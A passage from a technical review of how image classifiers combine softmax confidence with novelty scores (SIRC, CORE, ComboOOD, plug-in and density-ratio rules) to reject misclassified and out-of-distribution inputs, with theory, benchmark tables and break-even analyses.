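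Evenly spread class weights do not by themselves limit this cross-talk, though Yang and colleagues, who acknowledge the problem, argue that they would. With 1,000 evenly spread weight vectors, the cosine between any two is −1/999, so they are almost perpendicular. Nearly all of each other class's weight vector therefore lies in the space of the remainder, and those classes' logits depend mostly on the part that the classifier supposedly discards.

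The reported correlations also support the argument only weakly. For ResNet-18, the correlation is 0.30 in a test with house-number images, but in the supplement it is 0.08 within the in-distribution data and averages 0.07 within the novel datasets. Pooling in-distribution and novel inputs would produce such a difference. Pooling may also have inflated NNGuide's 0.75, since energy and the KNN distance each detect the house numbers fairly well.

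Correlation also doesn't predict how much the combination helps. WideResNet-40-2 had the highest correlation and the largest gain over the better of the two parts, 3.6 points, while ResNet-18 had a correlation of only 0.08 and the smallest gain, 1.8 points. CORE improved most over energy on the two transformers, ViT and Swin, but the cosine alone was already better than energy on both.

Using the lower of the two standardised scores would be closer to the logical "or" that Yang and colleagues describe. They tried a smooth version of this minimum, and its average AUROC was 83.8%, compared with 84.9% for the sum. Letting one score offset the other therefore seems to have helped on these benchmarks, which supports using the sum but is evidence against explaining it as an "or".

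Yang and colleagues' main results do not measure how well CORE detects misclassified inputs. It may do this poorly, since its energy term ranked errors much worse than MSP did in the ImageNet-200 experiment. The cosine term might help, because when the network labels a cat as a dog, the image's remainder could be atypical of dogs. When they replaced energy with MSP, the average novelty AUROC fell to 82.5%, still 3.3 points above MSP alone. That version might suit the joint task better, but they tested it only for novelty detection.

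### Combining signals of the same kind

ComboOOD adds two distances and doesn't use softmax confidence at all. As Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, define it, the score is

−√n log d_k + log N,

where d_k is a nearest-neighbour distance, n is the number of features and N is the density of a Gaussian fitted to training data, which falls as the Mahalanobis distance grows. The sum has no adjustable weight.

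The method combines a nearest-neighbour score with a Mahalanobis score, and works best when the two use different features. The nearest-neighbour score uses normalised features from the last hidden layer. The Mahalanobis score uses the smallest and largest values entering each activation layer, so it also captures information from early layers and the size of the activations, which normalisation removes. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the combination raised the average AUROC for far novel inputs from 82.4% with nearest neighbours alone to 85.9%. For near novel inputs, it lowered the AUROC from 80.2% to 78.8%, because the Mahalanobis score reached only 70.8% on them.

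Yang and colleagues use ComboOOD as a warning about combining signals from the same features. On ResNet-18, they report a correlation of −0.06 between its parts, which looks ideal, but they say the Mahalanobis part had an AUROC of 50% and contributed only noise. On ViT, the nearest-neighbour part fell to 36%. A useless score can have a low correlation with a good one, but the ResNet-18 case is a doubtful example. In Yang and colleagues' own results, ComboOOD reached 97.9% on house-number images, while the KNN distance reached only 85.8%. Uncorrelated noise could not have produced that improvement. Rajasekaran and colleagues measured 98.8% for their Mahalanobis part on the same kind of test.

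The failure on ViT depended heavily on the amount of reference data. Yang and colleagues gave each method about 1% of the ImageNet training images. With the full training set, the average AUROC of the KNN distance on ViT rose from 44.8% to 77.8%, and ComboOOD's from 71.2% to 83.7%. CORE's rose only from 84.3% to 85.1%, because it needs just one average direction per class. Its advantage is therefore larger when reference images are scarce.

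*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) compares combining similar signals with combining different ones on a CLIP model, which classifies images by matching them with text. Its distance scores compare an input's distance to training images the model classified correctly with its distance to those it misclassified. It also uses the margin between the two largest logits. The test images came from ImageNet and six altered versions of it, all with known classes, so the results concern classification errors, not novel inputs.

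| Score | Average AURC × 100 |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour score | 5.89 |
| Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores | 6.16 |
| Logit margin | 5.67 |
| Logit margin and MSP | 5.61 |
| Logit margin and nearest-neighbour score | 5.01 |

Adding a second distance made the ranking worse, and adding MSP to the logit margin barely changed it. Combining a distance with the margin helped much more. This fits the idea that signals from different sources are more likely to complement each other. However, SIRC+ shows that several feature-based scores can help together when the novel inputs vary.

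### Mahalanobis distance and CORE's cosine inside SIRC

The published SIRC experiments leave out two promising secondary scores. Xia and Bouganis tested the Mahalanobis distance alone but not within SIRC. Li and colleagues ran SIRC with the norm and the residual. Yang and colleagues did not include SIRC among their 16 baselines. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance as a coefficient on softmax and energy scores, but this simple product lacks SIRC's flat region for ordinary inputs.

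The Mahalanobis distance might be a good choice on BiT, where it detects novel inputs better than the residual does. Using both would probably add less, because their results rise and fall together across networks.

SIRC's default settings may work poorly with CORE's cosine. On ResNet-50, the cosine detects novel inputs with an average AUROC of 84.3%. If its values were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the average novel input would lie about 1.4 standard deviations below the in-distribution mean. SIRC's multiplier there is only 1.2, so SIRC would lose much of the signal. Raising a would make the multiplier grow at smaller drops in the cosine, but would also disturb the ranking of more of the correct predictions.

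## Which combination is best in theory, and can it be learned from data?

The formulas for SIRC, CORE and the other blends came from intuition and experiment. Probability theory gives the best possible formula if we know how likely the network is to mislabel each input and how much more common that input is among novel inputs than among familiar ones. In practice nobody knows the second quantity, so the optimal formula is mainly useful as a standard for judging the form of a blend's formula.

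### The optimal rule

Let e be the probability that the network's label is wrong if the input is in-distribution. When MSP is accurate, e = 1 − MSP. Let g = P_out(x)/P_in(x) be the density ratio, which is 3 for an image that is three times as common among novel inputs as among in-distribution ones.

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put a cost on each kind of mistake. Rejecting an in-distribution input costs c_in, accepting a novel one costs c_out, and accepting a misclassified one costs 1 − c_in − c_out. For inputs like x, the average cost of accepting is then (1 − c_in − c_out) e P_in(x) + c_out P_out(x), and the cost of rejecting is c_in P_in(x). Dividing both by P_in(x) gives the optimal rule, which is to reject when

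(1 − c_in − c_out) e + c_out g > c_in.

If c_in and c_out are both 0.2, the classifier should reject when 0.6e + 0.2g > 0.2, so the boundary is a straight line in e and g. It rejects a completely certain prediction (e = 0) when the ratio g exceeds 1. When g is 0, it rejects if the error probability e exceeds one third, and when g is 0.5, it rejects if e exceeds one sixth.

If two thirds of the stream is in-distribution, an input with e = 0 and g = 1 has a one-in-three chance of being novel, and so of getting a wrong label. Every other point on the line, including e = 1/3 and g = 0, has the same chance of a wrong label. In such a stream, the rule rejects an input exactly when the chance of a wrong label exceeds one third, whether the error would come from novelty or from misclassifying an in-distribution input.

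The chance that the label is right is also a product of two terms, the probability that the input is in-distribution and 1 − e. So neither a sum nor a product is best in general. If accepting an error and accepting a novel input are equally bad, the optimal rule is a weighted sum when the second score is a density ratio, and a product when it is the probability of being in-distribution. The same product works at every threshold, but the weights in the sum have to change with the threshold. In the same stream, raising the threshold for rejection from a one-third to a one-half chance of a wrong label changes the relative weights of e and g from 3:1 to 4:1.

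Two familiar rules are special cases. When c_out = 0, the classifier only needs a threshold on MSP, which is known as Chow's rule. When c_in + c_out = 1, the error probability drops out and the decision depends only on the density ratio. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) derives this second case from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For any given share of in-distribution inputs rejected, no other score rejects more novel inputs than the density ratio, so it also has the best possible AUROC for novelty detection.

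MSP alone can be far from optimal because it leaves out the chance that the input belongs to an unknown class. Suppose one picture has a 45% chance of showing a cat, a 5% chance of showing a dog and a 50% chance of showing an unknown animal, while another has chances of 89.1%, 9.9% and 1%. A perfect cat-and-dog classifier gives both pictures a 90% probability of cat and 10% of dog, so both have an MSP of 90%. Narasimhan and colleagues use such examples to show that thresholding MSP can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions, even when the novel inputs come only from classes missing from the training data.

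### Straight and curved boundaries

Because SIRC multiplies 1 − MSP by its novelty factor, it never rejects an input with an MSP of exactly 1. The optimal rule in the example rejects such an input whenever the ratio exceeds 1. Narasimhan and colleagues conclude that SIRC may be suboptimal in general, because it uses a product where the optimal rule uses a sum.

The two rules are easiest to compare if the exponential term in SIRC's factor equals the density ratio g, which makes SIRC's rejection score e(1 + g). This is a natural case because the ratio is an exponential function of the secondary score whenever that score is normally distributed with the same spread among familiar and novel inputs.

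| Input | e | g | Optimal: 0.6e + 0.2g | SIRC: e(1 + g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.30 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Confident but probably novel | 0.01 | 5 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Ambiguous and probably novel | 0.30 | 5 | 1.18 | 1.80 |

The optimal rule accepts only the first input, whose score is below 0.2. SIRC ranks the second input as the safest of the three. SIRC weights evidence of novelty in proportion to the error probability, whereas the optimal rule counts it in full.

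The optimal boundary is straight only when one axis shows the density ratio, so this does not imply that a plain weighted sum of MSP and the feature norm would be better than SIRC. When that axis shows the secondary score instead, the optimal boundary in this example is nearly vertical at high scores and bends towards higher MSP as the score falls, much like SIRC's. The main difference is that the optimal boundary reaches an MSP of 1 at a finite secondary score, whereas SIRC's only approaches 1.

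### The plug-in rule

Narasimhan and colleagues turn the theory into a method by putting estimates in place of the unknown quantities. Their plug-in rule takes a confidence score S_1, such as MSP, and a novelty score z that should estimate P_in/P_out, the inverse of g. It rejects when

(1 − c_in − c_out) S_1 + c_out (−1/z) < 1 − 2c_in − c_out.

The transform −1/z inverts the ratio and reverses its sign, so higher values still mean more familiar inputs. With both costs at 0.2, the classifier abstains when 0.6 × MSP − 0.2/z < 0.4, which matches the optimal rule if MSP and z are exact. To keep total rejections within a budget, the operator tunes a single number that determines both costs, but needs to know what share of the stream is in-distribution.

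They also prove that the plug-in rule's expected loss exceeds the optimum by at most four times the sum of two average errors: the error in the class probabilities, summed over classes, and the error in the probability that an input is in-distribution. Both averages are over a population that is half in-distribution and half novel. If the two errors are 0.02 and 0.03, the excess is at most 0.2. In the example, rejecting every input also has an expected loss of 0.2, so the guarantee becomes useful only when the estimates are very accurate.

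Feature norms and residuals are not estimates of a density ratio. If a norm of 500 were used as z, it would mean that the input was 500 times as common among familiar inputs as among novel ones. Halving the norm to 250 would lower the score by only 0.0004. If all norms were first divided by 500, the same halving would lower it by 0.2, as much as a drop in MSP of one third. The ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units, a problem SIRC avoids by standardising its secondary score. A negated residual is an even worse estimate, because a density ratio can't be negative. The error limit still holds formally for norms and residuals, but it is too large to guarantee anything.

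Narasimhan and colleagues nevertheless used the norm and the residual as z in their experiments, to match the SIRC variants they compared against. Half the test inputs were novel, and the penalty was 0.75 for accepting a novel input and 0.25 for accepting an error. The table shows the area under the resulting risk-coverage curve, averaged over the novel datasets, where lower is better.

| Network and training data | Novel datasets | MSP | SIRC, norm | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, norm | Plug-in, residual |
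|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 5 | 0.340 | 0.323 | 0.315 | 0.275 | 0.271 |
| BiT ResNet-101, ImageNet | 8 | 0.233 | 0.232 | 0.209 | 0.273 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-200 | 12 | 0.181 | 0.182 | 0.170 | 0.257 | 0.181 |

On CIFAR-100, the plug-in rule clearly outperformed SIRC with either score. On the ImageNet networks, the norm version did worse than plain MSP on all 20 tests. For BiT, the residual version did better than SIRC with the residual on five of the eight datasets but worse on Textures, Openimage-O and ImageNet-O, so the averages are almost equal. On ImageNet-200, its gains over SIRC were at most 0.010, while its losses reached 0.043 on Near-ImageNet-200 and 0.066 on ImageNet-O. The authors acknowledge that their rule often does worse than SIRC with the same scores when the density ratio estimates are inaccurate.

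The CIFAR-100 advantage also depends on the penalty for novel inputs and how common they are. With equal penalties of 0.5, the residual version averaged 0.256 and SIRC 0.265. With a penalty of 0.9 for novel inputs and 0.1 for errors, the averages were 0.267 and 0.344. When only 1% of the test inputs were novel, both methods and MSP scored between 0.062 and 0.065 on every dataset. A sum gives the novelty score more influence over confident predictions than SIRC does, which probably helps most when novel inputs are common and heavily penalized. The plug-in rule also had the advantage of being given the true share of novel inputs in each test, although the authors found that it was not sensitive to this number.

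### What in-distribution data can't determine

Franc, Paplham and Prusa, in *SCOD*, reach the same straight boundary from a slightly different problem. They require the classifier to accept at least a share q of in-distribution inputs, and minimise a weighted sum of the error rate among those it accepts and the share of novel inputs it accepts. If the second has weight w and the first 1 − w, the best score to threshold is

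e + (wq / (1 − w)) g.

With w = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the score is e + 0.9g. The formula doesn't include the share of novel inputs in the stream, so an operator doesn't have to guess it. The result holds for any classifier, however inaccurate. It also holds when some mistakes are worse than others, with e replaced by the expected loss. Setting the threshold requires only in-distribution inputs.

The ratio g is still unknown, and Franc and colleagues prove that it can't be learned from in-distribution data alone. Their theorem concerns PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, where an algorithm given enough examples must, with high probability, come as close to the optimum as desired. No algorithm can do this for the joint task using only in-distribution examples if it has to work for every possible distribution of novel inputs, except in the trivial case where there is no choice between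 selectors.

For example, a training set of cats and dogs is the same whether the novel inputs turn out to be foxes or cars. An algorithm that has only this training set must return the same rule in both cases, even though the best rule may differ between them.

The authors call attempts to get around this "futile" without assumptions about the data. SIRC assumes that novel inputs have lower secondary scores. Under the theorem, this may often be true but cannot be guaranteed, which is consistent with the experiments, where the residual helped on some novel datasets and misled on others.

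To see how much the shape of the rule matters, Franc and colleagues estimated the density ratio by training a logistic regression (a simple two-group classifier) on a ResNet-50's features to separate ImageNet images from a clean sample of novel ones. This is rarely possible in practice. They then used the estimate in both a weighted sum and SIRC. The table shows the area, in percent, under the curve of risk against the share of in-distribution inputs accepted, averaged over five novel datasets. Lower is better.

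| Score | Standard settings | Settings tuned on the test images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 12.7 | |
| Density ratio alone | 13.0 | |
| SIRC, MSP and density ratio | 9.9 | 6.3 |
| Weighted sum of 1 − MSP and density ratio | 6.1 | 5.3 |

The two signals perform about equally poorly alone, and combining them helps a lot. The sum is better than SIRC, but tuning SIRC shrinks the gap from 3.9 points to 1.0, so most of SIRC's disadvantage comes from its default settings rather than the shape of its boundary. Density ratios are probably very skewed, with a few huge values that inflate the standard deviation SIRC uses to set its scale. Tuned SIRC was slightly ahead on one dataset, NINCO (6.61 to 6.67), which doesn't contradict the theorem because MSP and the fitted ratio are only estimates.

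When ordinary novelty scores replace the fitted ratio, neither formula is consistently better. SIRC with the GradNorm score did better on the two datasets closest to ImageNet, with 17.0 on SSB-Hard and 13.0 on NINCO, compared with 17.4 and 13.4 for the best weighted sums reported. Weighted sums did better on the other three datasets.

### Learning from an unlabelled mixture

An operator can often record the inputs that a deployed classifier receives, which form an unlabelled mixture of familiar and novel ones. Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. both estimate the density ratio from such a mixture. They train a second classifier to tell the mixture from the labelled training data, then correct for the familiar inputs in the mixture.

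Let m be how common an input is in the mixture relative to the training data, and π the share of the mixture that is in-distribution. The density ratio is then

g = (m − π) / (1 − π).

If 90% of the mixture is familiar, an image with m = 0.9 has a ratio of 0, and one with m = 1 has a ratio of 1. An error of 0.05 in m changes the ratio by 0.5, enough to reverse many decisions. When novel inputs are rare, the ratio is therefore hard to estimate, even from a large log.

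The two methods differ in how they estimate π. Narasimhan and colleagues use a small set of inputs that are certainly familiar, for which m should equal π. Franc and colleagues' method, POSCOD, estimates π while training the second classifier, by adding a parameter that caps the classifier's estimated probability that an input came from the training data. For example, if the training set and the mixture are the same size and half the mixture is novel, even a typical cat photograph has only a two-thirds chance of coming from the training set, because the mixture also contains such photographs. An ordinary logistic classifier has no such cap. POSCOD assumes that the novel distribution doesn't contain a share of in-distribution inputs, since otherwise π would be ambiguous.

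When half of the mixture was novel, POSCOD's weighted sum averaged 5.8 on the five ImageNet tests, compared with 11.0 for SIRC using the same estimated ratio. When the ratio came from an ordinary logistic classifier, the weighted sum averaged 6.8 and SIRC averaged 7.6, and SIRC did better on iNaturalist. The better formula therefore helps most when the ratio is accurate.

The sample of novel inputs made a much larger difference than the formula. On SSB-Hard, the best combination with an ordinary novelty score reached 17.0, while POSCOD reached 6.4. However, the novel images in the mixture came from the same dataset as those in the test. The second classifier may have learned what distinguishes that dataset from ImageNet, which would not help with other novel images.

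Narasimhan and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. Their version trains one network with two outputs, the class probabilities and the density ratio. The table compares it with SIRC, which needs no mixture. Lower values are better.

| Novel test images | SIRC, residual | Mixture with the same novel dataset | Mixture with 300K Random Images | Mixture with OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
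| House numbers | 0.258 | 0.221 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Places | 0.333 | 0.199 | 0.305 | 0.182 |
| LSUN | 0.289 | 0.209 | 0.243 | 0.267 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.383 | 0.215 | 0.187 | 0.186 |
| Textures | 0.311 | 0.218 | 0.249 | 0.292 |

Training on one general photo collection and testing on another kind of image still beat SIRC on four of the five datasets. It did worse than SIRC on house numbers, where the simple plug-in rule with the residual, which uses no novel examples, reached 0.205. The result for Places ranged from 0.182 to 0.305 depending on which collection was in the mixture. The comparison with the matched mixture is not quite fair, because only 10% of that mixture was novel, against 90% of the other two. That difference may explain why the mismatched mixtures did better on the resized LSUN images. An operator who relies on logged inputs would need to refit the ratio as the stream changes.

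### Learning from a few novel examples

*The Devil is in the Wrongly-classified Samples* (Cen, Luan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the operator has one or five labelled examples of each novel class. Its first method, FS-KNN, uses these examples as reference points for a nearest-neighbour score. FS-KNN separated correct predictions from novel inputs better than softmax confidence did, but was much worse at separating correct predictions from errors.

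In their measurements, misclassified images were more similar in feature space to correctly classified images than to novel ones, which may explain why distances to reference images do little to identify errors. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, softmax uncertainty barely separated misclassified images from novel ones (an AUROC of 50.6%), but it separated both from correct predictions. A second method, FS-KNNS, combines the nearest-neighbour score with softmax uncertainty. It restored error detection and kept novelty detection at about the same level.

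This approach requires the operator to know which novel classes will arrive. It could suit a factory camera that regularly sees the same few foreign objects. It does not directly help with a class that has no examples, and there is no reason to expect examples of other classes to resemble that class.

A broader alternative is outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on a large set of unrelated images so that it becomes less confident on them. Cen and colleagues found that this improved the detection of novel inputs but not of errors. On a ResNet-50, it raised the AUROC for ordinary novelty detection from 75.6% to 84.4%, but for the joint task only from 84.9% to 88.8%. SIRC with entropy and the residual reached 87.7% on the joint task without outlier images. When the network started from weights trained on a larger dataset, SIRC scored higher, at 93.7% against 92.5%. Good features can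 therefore help as much as real outliers, at least on this test, which used TinyImageNet as the novel data.

### Learning from simulated shifts and known errors

When no novel examples are available, an operator can simulate them. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) trained a small network to decide which predictions to accept. Its inputs include the class probabilities and four outlier scores, one of them a nearest-neighbour distance, and it can learn to combine them in any way. For training, they altered familiar images with random sequences of operations such as rotation, shearing and contrast changes.

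The network is trained to accept predictions whose stated confidence is accurate, so that 70% of those with a confidence of 0.7 are right. This differs from the joint task because a prediction with a confidence of 0.3 is as acceptable as one with 0.9, provided both confidences are accurate. The goal suits the paper's main example, estimating a patient's risk of lung cancer from a scan, because a radiologist can use a 30% risk. Someone who wants to reject wrong labels would have to train the network to do that instead.

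Fisch and colleagues tested the learned blend on photographs with types of corruption absent from its training, and on 1,337 lung scans from another hospital. It reduced calibration error by 18% to 25% compared with typical alternatives such as confidence alone. None of the tests contained novel classes. They note that performance depends strongly on the chosen alterations, and that good ones may be hard to construct for other kinds of data. For the lung scans, they could only vary the mix of hospitals in the training data, and the results were less clear. The learned blend could become unreliable on a stream that differs from the training data in some other way. SIRC limits how much a misleading score can help a novel input, but the blend's flexible form provides no similar protection.

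For text, language models can now generate the unfamiliar examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) trains a version of Llama 2 to classify texts as negative, positive or novel, using synthetic texts as the novel examples. On four pairs of datasets, each with a familiar dataset and a closely related novel one, the model had lower risk than the standard confidence scores. This method uses an extra class instead of combining confidence and novelty signals, and its performance depends on whether the generated texts resemble the novel texts it later receives.

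Heng and Soh avoid using novel examples in another way. They apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to correct and wrong predictions instead of familiar and novel inputs, so the best score is the density of correct predictions divided by the density of wrong ones. In principle, "wrong" covers both errors and novel inputs, but their distance scores compare correct and wrong predictions on training images, which include no novel classes. A network that fits its training set almost perfectly would leave few wrong predictions to learn from.

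The simplest way they found to weight such a distance score when adding it to the logit margin is to balance the sizes of the two terms. They also prove that such a sum is optimal if the true densities have a matching product form. A different weight is optimal under a different assumption, so the proof doesn't help to choose the weight.

The table gives their results on ordinary ImageNet images for a CLIP model and for EVA, a supervised classifier. The figures are AURC × 100, so lower is better.

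| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 9.08 | 3.32 |
| SIRC, MSP and feature norm | 16.3 | 3.68 |
| Logit margin | 4.83 | 2.33 |
| Logit margin and best distance score | 3.98 | 2.26 |

Most of the improvement over MSP comes from the logit margin, especially on EVA. The margin has no maximum, so SIRC's formula can't use it as a primary score without a transformation. The distance score adds a useful amount on CLIP and needs little data to do so. With 1% of the labelled images, the nearest-neighbour version of the sum still reached 4.58, and with 0.1% it matched the margin alone.

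SIRC made the ranking of errors much worse on CLIP, where the feature norm evidently violates SIRC's assumptions. Heng and Soh tested SIRC only with the norm, so their result does not show how well it would work with the residual or the KNN distance. In a secondary test, their own scores also did best on datasets of novel classes.

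## When does blending cost more than it gains?

Blending usually catches more novel inputs but fewer misclassified ones. Whether total failures fall or rise depends largely on how common novel inputs are. A blend can also perform poorly because the softmax ranking it is meant to preserve was already poor.

### The break-even share of novel inputs

Suppose a share p of the stream is novel, and the classifier mislabels a share e of the in-distribution inputs. Let F_mis and F_nov be the FPR@95 values for misclassified and novel inputs. The share of all inputs that the classifier should reject but accepts is then

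(1 − p) × e × F_mis + p × F_nov.

Every score keeps 95% of correct predictions at this threshold, so the score with the fewest accepted failures also has the lowest error rate among accepted inputs. The table applies the formula to Xia and Bouganis's ImageNet-200 ResNet-50, which mislabels 19.01% of in-distribution images.

| Share of novel inputs | MSP | Energy | ViM | SIRC+ with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
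| 1% | 102 | 135 | 151 | 102 |
| 10% | 130 | 152 | 169 | 118 |
| 50% | 256 | 230 | 253 | 189 |

*Accepted failures per 1,000 inputs.*

Suppose a blend accepts ΔF_mis more of the errors than MSP does, and ΔF_nov less of the novel inputs. The two scores let through equally many failures when

p / (1 − p) = e × ΔF_mis / ΔF_nov.

ViM, the weighted difference of energy and residual, accepts 78.1% of the errors and 35.7% of the novel images, while MSP accepts 52.1% and 41.3%. The right-hand side is 0.87, so ViM beats MSP only if more than about 47% of the stream is novel. SIRC+, which adds the norm, residual and KNN distance to MSP, accepts 52.8% of the errors and 27.8% of the novel images, so it beats MSP if more than about 1% of the stream is novel. The 1% figure is imprecise because it depends on a difference of only about 13 errors, but it is clearly far below ViM's.

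If the two kinds of failure are not equally harmful, the right-hand side must be multiplied by the harm of an accepted error divided by the harm of an accepted novel input. When a novel input is three times as harmful as an error, ViM's break-even share falls to 23%. When an error is three times as harmful, ViM's share rises to 72% and SIRC+'s to about 3%.

The break-even point also depends on the classifier's accuracy. With the same FPR@95 values but an error rate of 5%, ViM would break even when 19% of inputs are novel, because it would have fewer errors to let through. On MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121, ViM accepts more misclassified inputs and more novel inputs than MSP, so no share of novel inputs makes it worthwhile. SIRC+ breaks even on these networks at about 2% and 2.5%, respectively.

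The results depend strongly on the kind of novelty, but an average over ten novel datasets doesn't show this. The next table splits the ResNet-50 results into the near and far groups described earlier, leaving ImageNet-O out of both.

| Score | All ten datasets | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 6.5% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| Energy | 28% | never | 15% |
| ViM | 47% | never | 20% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 2.7% | 7.1% | 1.7% |
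| SIRC, MSP and KNN distance | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

*Share of novel inputs above which each score beats MSP, with equal costs.*

When novel inputs resemble the known classes, energy and ViM accept more of them than MSP does, and they also accept more errors. Even when novel inputs are far from the known classes, energy and ViM make up for those extra errors only if at least 15% to 20% of the stream is novel. The SIRC variants need a much smaller share because they accept almost no extra errors.

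This agrees with Xia and Bouganis, who measured risk directly and found plain MSP best only when misclassifications made up nearly all of it. They first varied the share of in-distribution inputs while keeping the penalties equal, then varied the relative penalty while keeping half of the inputs novel. They report both the average penalty at the 95% threshold and an average over all thresholds, so the pattern does not depend on one operating point.

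On the near group, ViM and energy were worse than MSP in every setting. On the far group, they were much better than MSP when novel inputs were common. SIRC+ reduced the risk more than SIRC, mainly on far novel inputs.

### SIRC on CIFAR-100 and DeiT-B

Those results come from convolutional networks that Xia and Bouganis trained themselves. Li and colleagues tested SIRC on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and on DeiT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet. For the CIFAR-100 network, their near novel images are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and their far ones are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For the ImageNet network, the near sets are SSB-Hard and NINCO, and the far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Xia and Bouganis counted two of the three far ImageNet sets as near, so "near" and "far" do not mean quite the same thing in the two papers.

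| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.6 | 368.1 | 241.4 | 98.2 |
| SIRC, MSP and norm | 199.2 | 355.0 | 244.9 | 102.5 |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 198.9 | 354.7 | 245.2 | 102.9 |
| SIRC, entropy and norm | 198.5 | 349.5 | 264.1 | 118.8 |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 198.7 | 349.7 | 267.7 | 118.8 |
| Plug-in rule, norm | 202.6 | 368.1 | 244.5 | 102.0 |
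| Plug-in rule, residual | 199.3 | 357.4 | 245.5 | 102.6 |
| ViM | 270.5 | 359.4 | 299.9 | 139.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 339.5 | 464.7 | 252.5 | 99.2 |

*AURC × 1,000 on in-distribution and novel images together. Lower is better.*

On CIFAR-100, SIRC lowers AURC by about 2% with near novel inputs and by 4% to 5% with far ones. On DeiT-B, however, every variant is worse than plain MSP. With MSP as the primary score, AURC is about 1.5% higher on near inputs and 4% to 5% higher on far ones. With entropy as the primary score, it is about 10% higher on near inputs and 21% higher on far ones.

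The larger losses may have little to do with blending. Entropy alone may rank DeiT-B's predictions badly, as it did on BiT ResNetV2-101, and Li and colleagues give no result for entropy alone that would rule this out. The losses with MSP as the primary score are weak evidence because they are small differences in AURC from one network, although they occur with both secondary scores and both groups of novel images. The joint AURC doesn't show whether SIRC let through more errors, more novel inputs or both.

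Li and colleagues tuned each method on in-distribution validation images and on novel ones, which an operator usually lacks, so a shortage of novel examples does not explain SIRC's losses on DeiT-B. However, they chose the settings with the highest AUROC, and settings that suit novelty detection may not suit the joint task.

The plug-in rule, which adds its two signals instead of multiplying them, is also slightly worse than MSP on DeiT-B. On CIFAR-100, the version with the norm has no effect and the version with the residual is close to SIRC, whereas Narasimhan and colleagues found a clear advantage for the plug-in rule there. This may be partly because they penalized novel inputs three times as heavily as errors, while Li and colleagues count both equally.

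ViM's results fit the break-even calculation. On CIFAR-100, ViM does far worse than MSP when novel inputs are similar to the training data and slightly better when they are very different. With the DeiT-B model, it does worse in both cases.

### Two separate thresholds

Li and colleagues avoid blending the scores by using the rule described earlier, which accepts an input only if it passes separate thresholds for novelty and confidence. On a plot of the two scores, the accepted inputs fill a rectangle in the upper right corner. The rule therefore accepts an input that barely passes both thresholds but rejects one that narrowly misses the novelty threshold, even if its MSP is 0.999.

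They extend two existing measures, F1 and AURC, to evaluate the rule. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted inputs with a correct label, and recall, the share of in-distribution inputs that the classifier both accepts and labels correctly. With 10,000 in-distribution inputs, a classifier that accepts 7,000 correct predictions and 2,000 failures has a precision of 78%, a recall of 70% and an F1 of 74%. Their DS-F1 (for "double scoring") is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds reaches on the test set. DS-AURC is the area under the curve formed by the lowest risk that any pair reaches at each level of coverage.

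Neither measure can be worse than its single-score version, because the search over threshold pairs includes single-score rules. These are the pairs in which one threshold is so low that every input passes it, so only the other score matters. Even a random second score could appear to help, because among many pairs with the same coverage, some will exclude a few extra failures by chance. Pairing MSP with itself lowers the reported AURC on CIFAR-100 from 202.6 to 202.4, although the second copy adds no information.

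Better results on DS-F1 and DS-AURC therefore show what two thresholds could achieve if the operator knew the test labels. The differences between novelty scores are still informative. On DeiT-B, adding a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance lowers the best-case AURC from 241.4 to 226.2 for near inputs and from 98.1 to 77.3 for far ones. The 21% reduction on far inputs is unlikely to be due to chance, especially since GradNorm's best case on the same inputs is 97.8. DeiT-B's features evidently contain useful novelty information, even though SIRC gained nothing from the norm or the residual.

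A fairer test uses thresholds fixed in advance. Li and colleagues chose theirs on CIFAR-100 validation images with CIFAR-10 as the novel data, then applied them to CIFAR-100 test images with MNIST's handwritten digits as the novel data. The confidence score was MSP, and the novelty score was ReAct, which caps unusually large features before the network computes its logits.

| Images and thresholds | MSP only | ReAct only | Both |
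|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images, best thresholds | 31.5 | 31.7 | 33.2 |
| Test images, thresholds from validation | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Test images, best thresholds in hindsight | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

*F1 in percent.*

On the new data, two thresholds still give a higher F1 than MSP alone, 26.0 against 24.4. But the pair was chosen on the wrong kind of novel images, and its F1 is 5.9 points below that of the best pair in hindsight. That loss is more than three times the gain from adding the second threshold. The MSP threshold chosen in validation was 0.927, while the best one for the test was 0.371. A single MSP threshold suited to the test images would have reached 27.2, higher than the pair chosen in validation.

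The experiment covers one network, one novelty score and one change of novel data, and it does not include SIRC. The results suggest a modest benefit from using two thresholds, much smaller than the best-case measures imply.

An operator without novel examples could set both thresholds from correct in-distribution predictions. For example, the novelty threshold could reject the most unusual 1% of them, and the MSP threshold could reject enough of the rest to keep 95% of the original set. A useless novelty score would then reject only 1% of correct predictions. This would also allow a direct comparison with SIRC at the same threshold, which Li and colleagues do not report.

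A second threshold doesn't remove the need for a good confidence score. When Li and colleagues used ReAct for both scores on CIFAR-100, instead of MSP for confidence and ReAct for novelty, the best-case AURC for near inputs worsened from 199.6 to 213.5.

### When softmax confidence ranks errors badly

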